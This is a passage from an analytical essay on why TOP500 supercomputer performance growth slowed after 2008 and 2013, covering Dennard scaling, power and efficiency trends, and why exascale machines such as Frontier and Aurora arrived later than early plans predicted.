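| Roadrunner, June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 5.5 years |
| Titan, November 2012 | 17.59 petaflops | 6.7 years |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 33.86 petaflops | 7.4 years |
| Tianhe-2, November 2014 | 33.86 petaflops | 6.6 years |
| Summit, June 2018 | 122.3 petaflops | 6.7 years |

A machine 1,000 times faster than today's leader would be about 17 years away at the first rate and 22 at the third. The 5.5-year figure is an average over eighteen years in which growth never stayed at that rate for long, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

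A fitted line depends less on any one machine. For ten lists between June 2013 and November 2026, it gives 6.8 years, the same as for the total. This fit is rougher because four of the ten lists fall in Tianhe-2's first year and a half and none fall between June 2021 and June 2026. Still, most of these estimates are between 6.6 and 7.4 years, so seven years is a reasonable round number for the top system since 2013.

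The least reliable entry in the growth table is the 9.0 years for a tenfold increase, based on 2013 to 2018. The top system's speed rose less than fourfold in that period, so one machine arriving a little earlier or larger would have changed the rate considerably. According to TOP500, the Japanese machine Fugaku entered the list in June 2020 at 416 petaflops, when the next-fastest machine ran at about 149. Measured from Tianhe-2 to Fugaku's debut, the time for a tenfold increase is 6.4 years instead of 9.0.

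### Fewer new machines and older ones

Growth in the entry level has continued to slow since 2013. It averaged 49% a year from 2013 to 2018 and 29% a year from 2018 to June 2021, when the entry level was 1.52 petaflops, according to Strohmaier's 2021 slides. Since then it has averaged 12% a year, and at that pace a tenfold increase takes almost 20 years. The editors' charts mark only the breaks of 2008 and 2013, but this later slowing is larger than the one in 2008.

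Sandberg and Bostrom's curve for the 500th-ranked machine on the TOP500 list rises tenfold every 3.92 years, which would have put that machine at about 450 petaflops by November 2026. Only eight machines on the list are that fast.

A rising entry level pushes machines off the list. Suppose a new machine is four times as fast as the 500th. It drops out after about two years if the entry level grows by 94% a year, and after more than eight years if the entry level grows by 18%. The entry level, in turn, can rise only when new or upgraded machines displace the slowest ones.

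TOP500 measures this turnover by the rank that the last machine on each new list held, or would have held, on the previous list. If that machine ranked 200th, for example, faster machines pushed about 300 others off the list within six months.

| List | Former rank of the last machine | Machines displaced |
|---|---|---|
| June 2008 | 200 | 300 |
| June 2013 | 322 | 178 |
| November 2013 | 363 | 137 |
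| June 2014 | 384 | 116 |
| June 2018 | 372 | 128 |
| June 2026 | 475 | 25 |

The June 2008 turnover was the largest in the list's history up to then, and growth in the entry level began to slow right after it. TOP500 described the June 2018 turnover as typical of the previous four years but much lower than earlier levels. The last column gives the minimum number of machines that left the list, because owners also retire machines that are still fast enough to qualify.

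Strohmaier and colleagues report that until 2012, about 190 of the 500 machines on an average list were new. They give the average age of a listed machine as 1.26 years, but Strohmaier's slides give it as 7.6 months. The first figure is probably the average time a machine stays on the list, and the second is probably the average age. If 190 machines enter every six months and the list always has 500 places, a machine stays for an average of 500 ÷ 190 = 2.6 lists, or 1.3 years. Halfway through that stay, it is about eight months old.

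By 2018, according to Strohmaier, machines stayed in use about twice as long as before the slowdown. The 2021 slides show the average age of machines still rising and attribute the rise to weaker incentives to upgrade. They also link less frequent purchases to a more top-heavy list. The average machine was 2.6 times faster than the 500th in June 2008 and 13.7 times faster in November 2026. This widening gap is how the total can keep growing by 39% a year while the entry level grows by much less.

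### The November 2026 list

Only 27 of the 500 machines on the latest list are new (5.4%), which TOP500 (2026) calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". The top ten systems are the same as in June. If every future list had 27 new machines, a machine would stay on for an average of 500 ÷ 27 = 18.5 lists, or more than nine years. One list is weak evidence for a lasting rate, but it continues a long decline. The November 2020 list had already set a record for the fewest new entries.

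The total still rose by 4.4% in six months and the entry level by 7.3%. The fastest new machine, a South Korean system in 12th place, scored 342.6 petaflops, about two fifths of the increase in the total. According to 翁, the organizers see new hardware increasingly going into large AI clusters, so a list with little change does not mean the world has stopped building large computers.

*Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру. Що показав 68-й рейтинг TOP500* (2026), in the trade publication Компьютерное Обозрение, called the result a plateau effect. If the total kept growing by 4.4% every six months, a tenfold increase would take 27 years. But the total had grown by 25% in the previous six months, when LineShine appeared. Over the full year it grew by 31%, somewhat below the average of 40% since 2013, and a single large machine could make up the difference.

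In November 2020, when the total was 2.43 exaflops, the editors wrote of a "flattening performance growth curve." The total has grown eightfold in the six years since, a rate of tenfold every 6.6 years. On a logarithmic chart, "flattening" fairly describes the bend in the curve in 2013, after which the total continues upward along a shallower straight line.

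## Why did growth slow?

Until the early 2000s, each new generation of chips did far more computing on the same electricity. Then transistors kept shrinking, but their operating voltage almost stopped falling, so extra speed began to require extra power. For several years, supercomputer builders compensated by using more processors, new kinds of processor and larger electricity supplies. The slowdown appears in the lists only once these measures were no longer enough.

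### Dennard scaling

A transistor in a processor is a switch. Voltage on its gate, an electrode separated from the silicon by a thin insulating layer, lets current flow underneath. Every switch charges or discharges the gate and the attached wires, and this takes energy. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, give the resulting power as

P = a × C × F × V²,

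where C is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt), F the clock frequency, V the supply voltage and a the share of the capacitance that switches in an average clock cycle.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out at IBM how to shrink such a transistor without changing its behavior. They divided all its dimensions by a factor k, divided the voltages by k as well, and added k times as many impurity atoms to the silicon. The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same. The other quantities follow:

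- Capacitance is proportional to gate area divided by insulator thickness, so it changes by (1/k²) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k.
- Switching time is capacitance times voltage divided by current. Current also falls by k, so the time changes by (1/k × 1/k) ÷ (1/k) = 1/k, and the clock can run k times faster.
- Power per transistor is proportional to C × V² × F, so it changes by 1/k × 1/k² × k = 1/k².
- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on a chip.
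- Power per unit of area changes by 1/k² × k² = 1.

This last result, that a chip full of smaller, faster transistors produces no more heat than its predecessor, is called Dennard scaling. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with k = 5 by building transistors with insulators 1,000 and 200 ångströms thick. The small device's measured curves closely matched the large one's once voltage and current were reduced fivefold.

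According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), k, the factor by which a transistor's length and width shrink, has typically been 1.4 per generation of chips. A chip of the same size then holds 1.4² = 1.96 times as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often and drawing 1 ÷ 1.96 = 0.51 times the power. The chip therefore performs 1.96 × 1.4 = 2.74 times as many switching operations per second using the same power.

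### Leakage

The 1974 paper noted one exception to the rules, the current that leaks through a transistor when it is off. A transistor turns on when its gate reaches the threshold voltage. Below that voltage, some electrons still have enough thermal energy to get across, and their number rises exponentially as the threshold is lowered. Temperature sets the voltage scale of this effect, which is about 26 millivolts at room temperature and doesn't change when the transistor is made smaller. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that leakage current grows tenfold for each 100 millivolts taken off the threshold.

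Threshold voltages were once around 800 millivolts, and leakage was too small to matter. Four generations of scaling reduce the threshold to 800 ÷ 1.4⁴ = 208 millivolts, a cut of 592 millivolts. As a rule of thumb, leakage per micrometer of transistor width rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts cut from the threshold, so it grows by a factor of 10^5.9, or about 800,000.

Some leakage is worth accepting, because a low threshold makes a transistor faster. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, estimate that the best compromise comes when leakage power is about 30% of switching power. Suppose a chip reaches that point at a threshold of 208 millivolts. One more generation would lower the threshold to 149 millivolts and multiply leakage by about four, to some 120% of switching power. Designers therefore stopped lowering the threshold. They couldn't lower the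 supply voltage much either, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold.

Sources date the end of Dennard scaling differently because voltage scaling faded over several chip generations. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey dates the end to about 2000, Kogge and Resnick date it to 2004, and The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moores law* (2026) dates it to 2007. About 2005 is a fair summary.

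### Constant voltage and stalled clocks

The table repeats the calculation for k = 1.4 with the supply voltage held constant. All values are relative to the previous generation.

| Quantity | Dennard scaling | Constant voltage, faster clock | Constant voltage, same clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per area | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Capacitance | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
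| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Energy per switch | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Power per transistor | 0.51 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Power per area | 1 | 1.96 | 1.4 |

If clock speed rises as before, power per area nearly doubles with each generation. Even at the old clock speed, it rises by 40%. To keep power per area constant, the designer must slow the clock to 0.71 times its former speed or leave some of the transistors idle. Either way, a chip with a fixed power supply gains a factor of 1.4 in performance per generation instead of 2.74. Since 1.4³ = 2.74, it now takes three generations to make the progress that used to take one.

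Chips had no spare cooling capacity for the extra heat. Horowitz and colleagues found that power density had already risen 30-fold since the mid-1980s, mainly because designers had roughly doubled the clock frequency in each generation, although the transistors alone would have allowed only a 1.4-fold increase. By the early 2000s, processors used close to 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the physical limit for air cooling.

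Clock speeds stopped rising at about 3 gigahertz in 2004. According to Kogge and Resnick, the semiconductor industry's 2006 projections still implied 20 gigahertz by 2012, which was a correct estimate of how fast transistors could switch but did not account for the heat. TOP500 reports that the supercomputer LineShine runs at 1.55 gigahertz.

### How supercomputers kept growing

Kogge and Resnick found that the average Linpack speed of the ten fastest machines grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year both before and after 2004, but the source of the growth changed. Before 2004, each processor chip had a single core (the unit that executes a program), and clock speeds rose, in some years by more than half. After 2004, clock speeds were flat, the number of cores per chip grew by about 30% a year, and the number of cores per machine grew much faster than before.

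Several slow cores can do more work per watt than one fast core. The National Research Council compares two Intel designs, the i486 and the later Pentium 4, as if both used the same transistors. The Pentium 4 is about 6 times faster but draws 23 times the power. The power for one Pentium 4 could run 23 cores of the older design, with a combined speed about 3.8 times the Pentium's. But there is a limit to how much a designer can simplify a core, and in 2011 the Council expected multicore chips to reach their own power limit "within a few years".

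Accelerators are extra processors, usually graphics chips (GPUs), with many simple arithmetic units. *An Analysis of System Balance and Architectural Trends Based on Top500 Supercomputers* (Sim, Khan and Vazhkudai, 2020) counts 19 machines with accelerators on a 2011 Top500 list and 139 at the end of 2018. Among the 27 machines that ranked in the top five between 2009 and 2018, those with accelerators averaged 5.5 gigaflops per watt, compared with 1.1 for the others.

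Age explains part of that fivefold difference, because most of the recent machines have accelerators. Titan, which had accelerators, and Sequoia, which didn't, both led the list in 2012 with nearly equal efficiencies of 2.14 and 2.18 gigaflops per watt. The advantage was clearer later in the decade, when Piz Daint reached 8.91 with accelerators and Cori reached 3.56 without them. Adding accelerators also gives only a one-time gain, and The Next Platform (2019) points out that accelerators' clock speeds aren't rising either.

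Builders also bought larger machines that used more electricity. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) reports that the highest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017 (the article prints kilowatts by mistake). A computing center that has used up its building's power supply must put up a new building, wait for more efficient hardware or rent computing elsewhere. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a machine drawing 17.8 megawatts all year costs about $16 million. For LineShine, at 42.2 megawatts, it would cost about $37 million.

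The difficulty of programming many cores is a less direct limit. Doubling a processor's clock speed reliably doubles the speed of a program, but doubling the number of cores does so only if the work divides cleanly among them. Linpack divides very well, so this difficulty hardly lowers a machine's score, but it does make a larger machine less useful to its buyer. *Myths and Legends in High-Performance Computing* (Matsuoka, Domke and colleagues, 2023) notes that programs with complicated patterns of memory access have been hard to move to GPUs. Memory bandwidth has also lagged behind processing speed. In the sample studied by Sim and colleagues, the best machine of 2009 could move 1.2 bytes to or from memory for each operation at peak speed, while Summit, the leader in 2018, could move 0.13.

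### The separate slowing of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It outlasted Dennard scaling, which concerns power rather than density. By the mid-2000s, the insulating layer in a transistor's gate was so thin that current also leaked through it. In 2007, according to The Shape of Code, a redesigned gate with a hafnium-based insulator let transistors keep shrinking. Chips kept gaining transistors, but each generation's energy savings were smaller.

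A slowing of Moore's law therefore can't explain the break of 2008, when transistor density was still improving on schedule. It could have contributed later. Matsuoka and colleagues say the cost of a transistor is flattening and may rise, because the newest factories are so expensive. Once the cost stops falling, a buyer with a fixed budget gets few extra transistors from a new generation, however small they are.

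In 2019, Strohmaier expected the end of Moore's law to immediately cause another large drop in growth. Growth in the list's total has shown no such drop. Growth in the entry level has slowed further since 2018. This could be because small buyers are getting fewer transistors for their money, or because buyers are spending their money on machines that are never listed.

### Testing Strohmaier's explanation

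Strohmaier blames the end of Dennard scaling for both breaks. In a talk reported by The Next Platform, he said they came five years apart because two groups of buyers responded differently. Most machines near the bottom of the list belong to companies, which are sensitive to price. When new machines stopped offering the expected improvement, companies delayed purchases or bought less performance, so growth at the entry level slowed almost at once. Government laboratories at the top instead waited longer and saved up for larger machines. By 2013 they could not extend the wait any further, partly because they also needed newer memory, storage and networks.

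If the total's underlying growth had already fallen from 80% to 40% a year in 2008, then as a rough estimate, temporary measures must have added a factor of (1.8 ÷ 1.4)⁵ = 3.5 over the five years to 2013. The average age of a listed machine roughly doubled in that time. If buyers waited twice as long and saved all the money, each new machine would be twice as large. This saving-up could at most have doubled the total, because the old machines also stayed in use longer. Accelerators and larger budgets would have to supply the rest of the factor of 3.5.

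Longer replacement cycles, sometimes offered as a separate cause, slow growth only while they are still lengthening, so they could explain a slowdown lasting since 2013 only if they had kept getting longer. If the speed per watt or per dollar of new machines had kept improving at the old rate, buyers' delays would explain the slowdown. But speed per watt improved more slowly, as the efficiency figures below show.

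The 2008 recession fits the first break better than the second. A recession reduces purchases for a few years, and growth should then return to its old rate, perhaps after some catching up. Instead, growth in the entry level kept slowing, while the total stayed on its old trend through the recession. The recession may have made the first break sharper, but it can't have kept growth low for eighteen years.

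Feldman raises a related possibility, that the market may be weakening. Between 2012 and 2017, the analyst firm Hyperion cut its forecast for annual growth in supercomputer server sales from 7.3% to 5.8%. Another firm, Intersect360, lowered its forecast from 7.0% in 2010 to 4.7%, although its earlier figure covered more than servers. A drop of about two percentage points in spending growth is far too small to halve performance growth.

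Some buyers may also have delayed purchases around 2019 to wait for exascale machines, but the slowdown started long before then and has continued since. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* suggested that buyers were waiting in November 2019, when the top 24 machines were all holdovers and the total had risen by only 6% in six months. Universities and companies had reason to let the large laboratories try the new designs first. If waiting had been the main cause, purchases should have surged after exascale machines started running in 2022. But only 45 new machines joined the list in November 2025, according to The Next Platform (2025), and 27 a year later. The 2019 article attributed the longer trend to the end of Dennard scaling.

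The shift of new hardware into AI clusters may help explain the very low turnover in 2026, but it came too late to explain the slowdowns in 2008 and 2013.

### Efficiency and power budgets

A machine's speed is its efficiency, in gigaflops per watt, multiplied by the power it draws. Three machines that led the list show how much efficiency and power each contributed to growth. The power figures come from Semiconductor Engineering's *Supercomputing efficiency lags performance gains* for Roadrunner, from Feldman for Tianhe-2 and from TOP500 for LineShine.

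| Machine | First on the list | Linpack speed | Power | Gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 petaflops | 2.345 megawatts | 0.44 |
| Tianhe-2 | June 2013 | 33.86 petaflops | 17.8 megawatts | 1.90 |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2,198 petaflops | 42.2 megawatts | 52.1 |

From Roadrunner to Tianhe-2, speed rose 33-fold, made up of a factor of 4.3 from efficiency and 7.6 from power. From Tianhe-2 to LineShine, it rose 65-fold, with a factor of 27 from efficiency and only 2.4 from power. The yearly growth rates are:

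| Period | Speed | Efficiency | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2013 | 101% | 34% | 50% |
| 2013 to 2026 | 38% | 29% | 7% |

Efficiency grew almost as fast after 2013 as before, but growth in power use fell sharply. That fall accounts for about nine tenths of the top system's slowdown, measured on a logarithmic scale so that the two growth rates add.

These results depend on the machines chosen, because Tianhe-2 and LineShine were less efficient than their American rivals. The calculation can instead use Titan in November 2012 and El Capitan in November 2025, the date of its current score. El Capitan's efficiency is 60.94 gigaflops per watt (TOP500, 2026). With these machines, efficiency growth falls from 43% to 29% a year and power growth from 33% to 10%. The drop in power growth still accounts for about two thirds of the slowdown.

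Growth in energy efficiency had slowed earlier, as the physics would suggest. Under ideal Dennard scaling, work per watt grows by a factor of 2.74 with each two-year generation, or 66% a year. At constant voltage it grows by 18% a year. Koomey's original estimate, based on computers since the 1940s, was a doubling every 1.57 years, or 55% a year. His later *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* found a doubling time of 2.6 years after 2000, or 31% a year. *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, by Alberto Prieto and colleagues (2025), found that the highest efficiency among supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years from 2008 to 2023, or 35% a year. Both later rates are well below the Dennard rate but above the constant-voltage rate, probably because accelerators and other design changes made up part of the loss.

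This evidence supports Strohmaier's account, though electricity deserves more weight. Chip efficiency began to grow much more slowly in the early 2000s, and the leading machines stayed on the old trend until 2013 by drawing 50% more power every year. That increase couldn't continue, because at the same rate the leader in 2026 would need 17.8 × 1.5¹³ megawatts, or about 3.5 gigawatts, roughly the output of three large nuclear reactors. If power budgets stopped growing, the fastest machine could get faster only as quickly as its efficiency improved. At 29% to 35% a year, a tenfold increase in speed would take between 7.6 and 9 years.

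## Why did exascale machines arrive late?

Roadrunner reached a petaflops on Linpack in June 2008. The first listed machine to reach an exaflops, a thousand times faster, was Frontier in May 2022. American planners had first aimed to reach an exaflops in 2015, and then in 2018. Their main obstacle was electricity, because an exaflops machine built with the chips of those years would have needed far more power than laboratories were willing to supply. But the early targets assumed faster progress than supercomputers had ever made, so the missed dates exaggerate the slowdown.

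### The DARPA study

In 2007 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked whether computers could become a thousand times more capable by 2015. Peter Kogge of the University of Notre Dame led the group of 22 experts who studied the question. Kogge pointed out in IEEE Spectrum (2011) that DARPA had allowed half the time that the previous thousandfold advance, from teraflops to petaflops, had taken.

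The group's 2008 report, reprinted in full in *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010), limits the largest machine to 500 racks and 20 megawatts. Reaching an exaflops on 20 megawatts requires 50 gigaflops per watt. Roadrunner achieved 0.44, so efficiency had to improve 114-fold in seven years, almost doubling every year. Even ideal Dennard scaling, which improves efficiency by 66% a year, would not have reached that level until late 2017.

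The group named four obstacles:

- Energy: no combination of mature technologies came close to the power limit. Moving data between chips or across a machine room looked harder to make efficient than the arithmetic itself.
- Memory: existing technology couldn't hold enough data, or deliver it fast enough, within the same power limit.
- Concurrency: since clock speeds had stopped rising, a program might have to keep a billion separate threads of work going at once.
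- Reliability: a machine with more parts, running at lower voltages, breaks down more often. The usual remedy was to save the state of a program regularly and restart from the last copy, but on a machine this large the saving itself would take up too much of the time.

The group's most efficient design was created from scratch. Kogge (2009), in *Exascale Computing*, describes it as 166 million cores in 583 racks, drawing 67 to 68 megawatts under "aggressive assumptions". It had 3.6 petabytes of memory, slightly less than the 4 petabytes that IBM's team wanted for a model of the human cortex. Kogge expected gradual improvements to existing designs to reach exascale in "at best 2020ish", which proved much more accurate than the 2015 target.

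### The official dates slip

The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories run many of the world's fastest computers, took up the goal and held a workshop in December 2009 on building exascale computers by 2018. The workshop report, *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, keeps the 20-megawatt limit and puts typical energy costs at $1 million per megawatt, evidently per year. Some projections for an exascale machine exceeded 100 megawatts, which the participants considered impractical. *Exascale Computing Technology Challenges* gives the same date and power limit and adds a maximum price of $200 million.

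By 2013 the department was talking about 2020 as the date for an exascale machine. It asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, to review the technical problems. JASON's *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013) judged that a machine with a peak speed of one exaflops was likely to be feasible within 20 megawatts in six to ten years, between 2019 and 2023, but that it would have too little memory for many of the department's programs. One byte of memory per FLOPS, a common ratio before 2004, would have cost about $1 billion even at the prices expected for 2020. The department usually spent $100 million to $200 million on a whole machine.

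JASON advised the department not to aim for an exascale machine by 2020. It recommended building intermediate machines of up to 100 petaflops that had better memory and drew 5 megawatts or less. It also expected no significant harm to national security if the date slipped, which weakened one of the arguments for hurrying.

The U.S. Department of Energy's public dates for an exascale machine were inconsistent. In June 2013 it told Congress that building one by 2022 would probably need at least $1 billion to $1.4 billion, according to insideHPC's *DOE Report* (2013). Three months later, in *DOE Exascale Initiative*, Kusnezov, Binkley and colleagues (2013) told the Energy Secretary's advisory board to expect exascale computing in "the 2020 timeframe". The department's next plan, *Preliminary Conceptual Design for an Exascale Computing Initiative* (2014), moved the date to 2023.

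The 2014 plan also set a harder goal than building one machine that could pass an exaflops on Linpack. The department intended to buy at least two "capable" exascale systems, which it defined as delivering a hundred times the sustained performance of existing machines on real work.

The department approved the need for an Exascale Computing Project in July 2016. By March 2017, Messina and Lee (2017), in *The U.S. Exascale Computing Project*, had presented a seven-year plan costing $3.5 billion to $5.7 billion. They expected a first exascale system in 2021 and "capable" systems in use by 2023. The plan also widened the power limit to between 20 and 30 megawatts. The Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee's *Exascale Computing Initiative Review* (2015) had advised the department to treat 20 megawatts as an aspiration rather than a fixed requirement. The department's budget requests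 for fiscal years 2018 and 2019 kept 2021 as the date for a first machine.

### Horst Simon's bet

Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, one of the TOP500's editors, bet $1,000 in 2010 that no exascale machine would exist by 2019. Thomas Lippert, who headed the supercomputing center at Jülich in Germany, took the other side. They doubled the stakes at a conference in June 2011, according to Scientific Computing World's *Contrary bets on a computational future*. Simon complained there that "everyone is talking about exascale but nobody is doing anything about it."

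Simon gave his full argument in May 2013, in the TOP500 interview *No Exascale for You!*. Lippert would win their bet if a machine led the list with a Linpack score above one exaflops by November 2019. Many people expected this because they extrapolated the TOP500 trend in a straight line, but Simon thought that method had stopped working. Builders were pursuing three rival designs: powerful general-purpose cores, many simple low-power cores, and accelerators. A laboratory that chose the wrong one would force its users to adapt their software more than once. Simon also argued that moving data would soon take more energy than computing with it, and that Congress had not provided enough money.

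Simon still wanted exascale machines. One use he mentioned was simulating a human brain in real time, which he estimated would take 1 to 10 exaflops and 4 petabytes of memory.

Simon was too pessimistic about power. He said the most efficient machine needed one to two megawatts per petaflops, which would be one to two gigawatts for an exaflops. Titan, the leader at the time, needed less than half a megawatt per petaflops. The Register (2013) was too optimistic, estimating that an exascale machine built from Titan's technology would need 144 megawatts. That figure is Titan's 8 megawatts multiplied by 18, but an exaflops is 56 times Titan's 18 petaflops. The correct result is about 450 megawatts, which agrees with the "hundreds of MW" in the Energy Department's 2014 plan.

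Simon also believed that recent efficiency gains came from a one-time switch to accelerators and simpler cores, and that there was "no more magic" to come. Efficiency actually rose 24-fold from Titan to Frontier, but that took nine and a half years, so Simon still won the bet easily. In November 2019 the fastest machine, Summit, ran at 148.6 petaflops (Getov, 2020, *Are Supercomputers Going to Reach the Exaflop per Second Barrier Soon?*), about a seventh of the speed Lippert needed.

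### The first five exascale machines

Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, entered the TOP500 list on May 30, 2022, with 1.102 exaflops. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives its efficiency as 52.23 gigaflops per watt, which implies a power draw of 21.1 megawatts. Four more machines have followed. The scores and power figures below come from TOP500 (2026), and the last column divides one by the other.

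| Machine | Site | First list at one exaflops or more | Linpack speed, June 2026 | Power | Power per exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge, US | June 2022 | 1.353 exaflops | 24.6 MW | 18.2 MW |
| Aurora | Argonne, US | June 2024 | 1.012 exaflops | 38.7 MW | 38.2 MW |
| El Capitan | Livermore, US | November 2024 | 1.809 exaflops | 29.7 MW | 16.4 MW |
| JUPITER Booster | Jülich, Germany | November 2025 | 1.000 exaflops | 15.8 MW | 15.8 MW |
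| LineShine | Shenzhen, China | June 2026 | 2.198 exaflops | 42.2 MW | 19.2 MW |

JUPITER was the first exascale machine outside the United States, according to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System*. It is at Lippert's old center in Jülich and reached exascale six years after the bet's deadline. It is the only one of the five that draws less than 20 megawatts in total.

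Simon worried about the competition between designs, which never produced a single winner. Four of the machines use accelerators, but LineShine, the fastest, has only general-purpose processors (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026).

Frontier may not have been the first machine capable of an exaflops. In 2021, reports credited two Chinese systems, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, with exascale speeds. Their owners never submitted Linpack scores to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* attributes this to political tension between China and the United States. The outside evidence was an entry for the Gordon Bell Prize, and some observers doubted that the machines were exascale in 64-bit arithmetic. If the reports were right, a machine reached an exaflops about a year before Frontier did.

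Japan's Fugaku passed an exaflops earlier still, in June 2020, when it scored 1.4 exaflops on the lower-precision variant of Linpack. On standard Linpack it reached 442 petaflops. According to insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022), the TOP500 also argued that Fugaku could be called an exascale machine because its theoretical peak was above an exaflops. That peak must be for lower precision, since the TOP500's table gives a 64-bit peak of 537 petaflops.

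### Power

The efficiency of the best large machines at a given date determines how much power an exascale machine would have needed then. The next table generously assumes that a builder could have scaled up existing machines without losing efficiency.

| Technology | Date | Gigaflops per watt | Power for one exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 0.44 | 2,290 MW |
| Titan | November 2012 | 2.14 | 467 MW |
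| Designs existing at the end of 2019, from Getov's estimate | November 2019 | 10 | 100 MW |
| Frontier | May 2022 | 52.2 | 19 MW |

Getov estimated that 2019 designs could deliver about 200 petaflops from 20 megawatts, so an exaflops would need 100 megawatts. He expected a machine to reach an exaflops on Linpack soon, but called a fivefold gain in efficiency over those designs unrealistic as a basis for planning. Frontier achieved that gain little more than two years later.

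Frontier was the first leading machine to meet the efficiency goal that the DARPA group had set for 2015. Efficiency had improved by about 41% a year since Roadrunner, but meeting the goal on time would have required 97% a year. This shortfall affected every builder in every country, so even a well-run project would not have produced an exascale machine by 2015.

But the 20-megawatt ceiling was partly a choice. The owners of Aurora and LineShine accepted about twice as much power. If the Energy Department had planned for 40 megawatts from the start, builders would have needed only 25 gigaflops per watt, and efficiency, growing 41% a year, would have reached that level two years earlier, in 2020. Planning for 100 megawatts might have saved another two or three years, but the electricity would have cost around $100 million a year, half the maximum purchase price.

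The DARPA group's other three obstacles did less to delay the first exaflops, because Linpack avoids much of the difficulty by performing many operations on each number it fetches from memory. JASON calculated that a program needing a new number from memory for every operation would use 1.3 gigawatts at exascale with 2013 technology and 320 megawatts with 2020 technology. Such a program can't run anywhere near an exaflops on a 20-megawatt machine. Frontier and LineShine each reach only about 1% of their Linpack scores on HPCG, a benchmark limited by memory access.

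The effect of late funding is harder to assess. The DARPA group had wanted special research to start before 2010 so that machines could follow in 2015, but the Energy Department did not approve its main project until 2016. Earlier money might have produced efficient chips sooner, but it could hardly have closed the whole gap between 41% and 97% annual growth.

### Aurora

Aurora's troubles had more to do with one supplier, Intel. In April 2015 the Energy Department announced that Aurora, with a peak of 180 petaflops, would arrive at Argonne National Laboratory in 2018, according to Route Fifty's *DOE spending $200M on next-gen supercomputer* (2015). Intel was the main contractor, and the design relied on its planned Knights Hill processor. insideHPC's *With Exascale Looming, this is an Exciting Time for Computational Science* (2017) reports that Intel couldn't deliver on time.

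The department then changed the order instead of waiting for the original machine. Feldman (2017), in *Retooled Aurora Supercomputer Will Be Americas First Exascale System*, describes a new Aurora of more than one exaflops, due for delivery in early 2021 and full acceptance a year later. The change postponed Aurora by three years but brought the first American exascale machine forward from 2023 to 2021. The Next Platform's *Plans for First Exascale Supercomputer in U.S. Released* warned that combining an earlier date with a completely new architecture was risky.

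The second schedule failed too. In July 2020 Intel disclosed that the manufacturing process it had planned to use for Aurora's graphics chips was about a year behind target. By October, Paul Dabbar, an under secretary at the Energy Department, expected Frontier to come first, in 2021, with Aurora "not very long after", according to insideHPC's *DOE Under Secretary Dabbar's Exascale Update* (2020). Aurora passed an exaflops in 2024, two years after Frontier. Its Linpack score was 1% above that threshold and only 51% of its theoretical peak.

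Aurora's delay had a limited effect on when the first exaflops machine arrived. If Intel had met the 2017 schedule and the machine had worked at full scale immediately, Aurora could have entered the list in June or November 2021, six to twelve months before Frontier. It would probably have used more power per exaflops than Frontier, since even the finished Aurora needs twice as much.

Frontier also missed its own target of 2021 by about five months. El Capitan slipped further: Tom's Hardware still expected it in 2023, but it entered the TOP500 list in November 2024. Delays of this size are ordinary for large machines and don't accumulate from one project to the next. Slow efficiency growth has a cumulative effect, because every later machine starts from a lower level of efficiency.

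### Official plans and the trend line

How late Frontier was depends on the forecast. The trend date in the table comes from the line fitted to the leading machines of 1993 to 2008. That line reaches 457 petaflops in June 2018 and one exaflops 1.2 years later.

| Expectation | Made in | Date for exascale | Frontier's arrival, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA study | 2008 | 2015 | About 7 years late |
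| Energy Department workshop | 2009 | 2018 | About 4 years late |
| TOP500 trend line | Data to 2008 | September 2019 | 2.7 years late |
| Energy Department briefing | September 2013 | Around 2020 | About 2 years late |
| Energy Department report to Congress | June 2013 | 2022 | On time |
| Energy Department plan | 2014 | 2023 | About a year early |
| Exascale Computing Project | 2017 | 2021 | About 5 months late |

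DARPA's target was four years ahead of the trend, so only about 2.7 years of the seven-year delay reflect slower growth. The Energy Department's date of 2018 was about a year ahead of the trend. The trend is the more relevant comparison for brain emulation, because Sandberg and Bostrom, like the IBM team, extrapolated from past growth rather than from government plans.

The later official dates look better because planners set them after the power problem had become clear and the growth of the largest machines had begun to slow. In May 2014 Jack Dongarra predicted that the United States would probably reach exascale "around 2022" (*DOE documents challenges in reaching the level of exascale computing*, 2014).

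## Does the list still count the largest computers?

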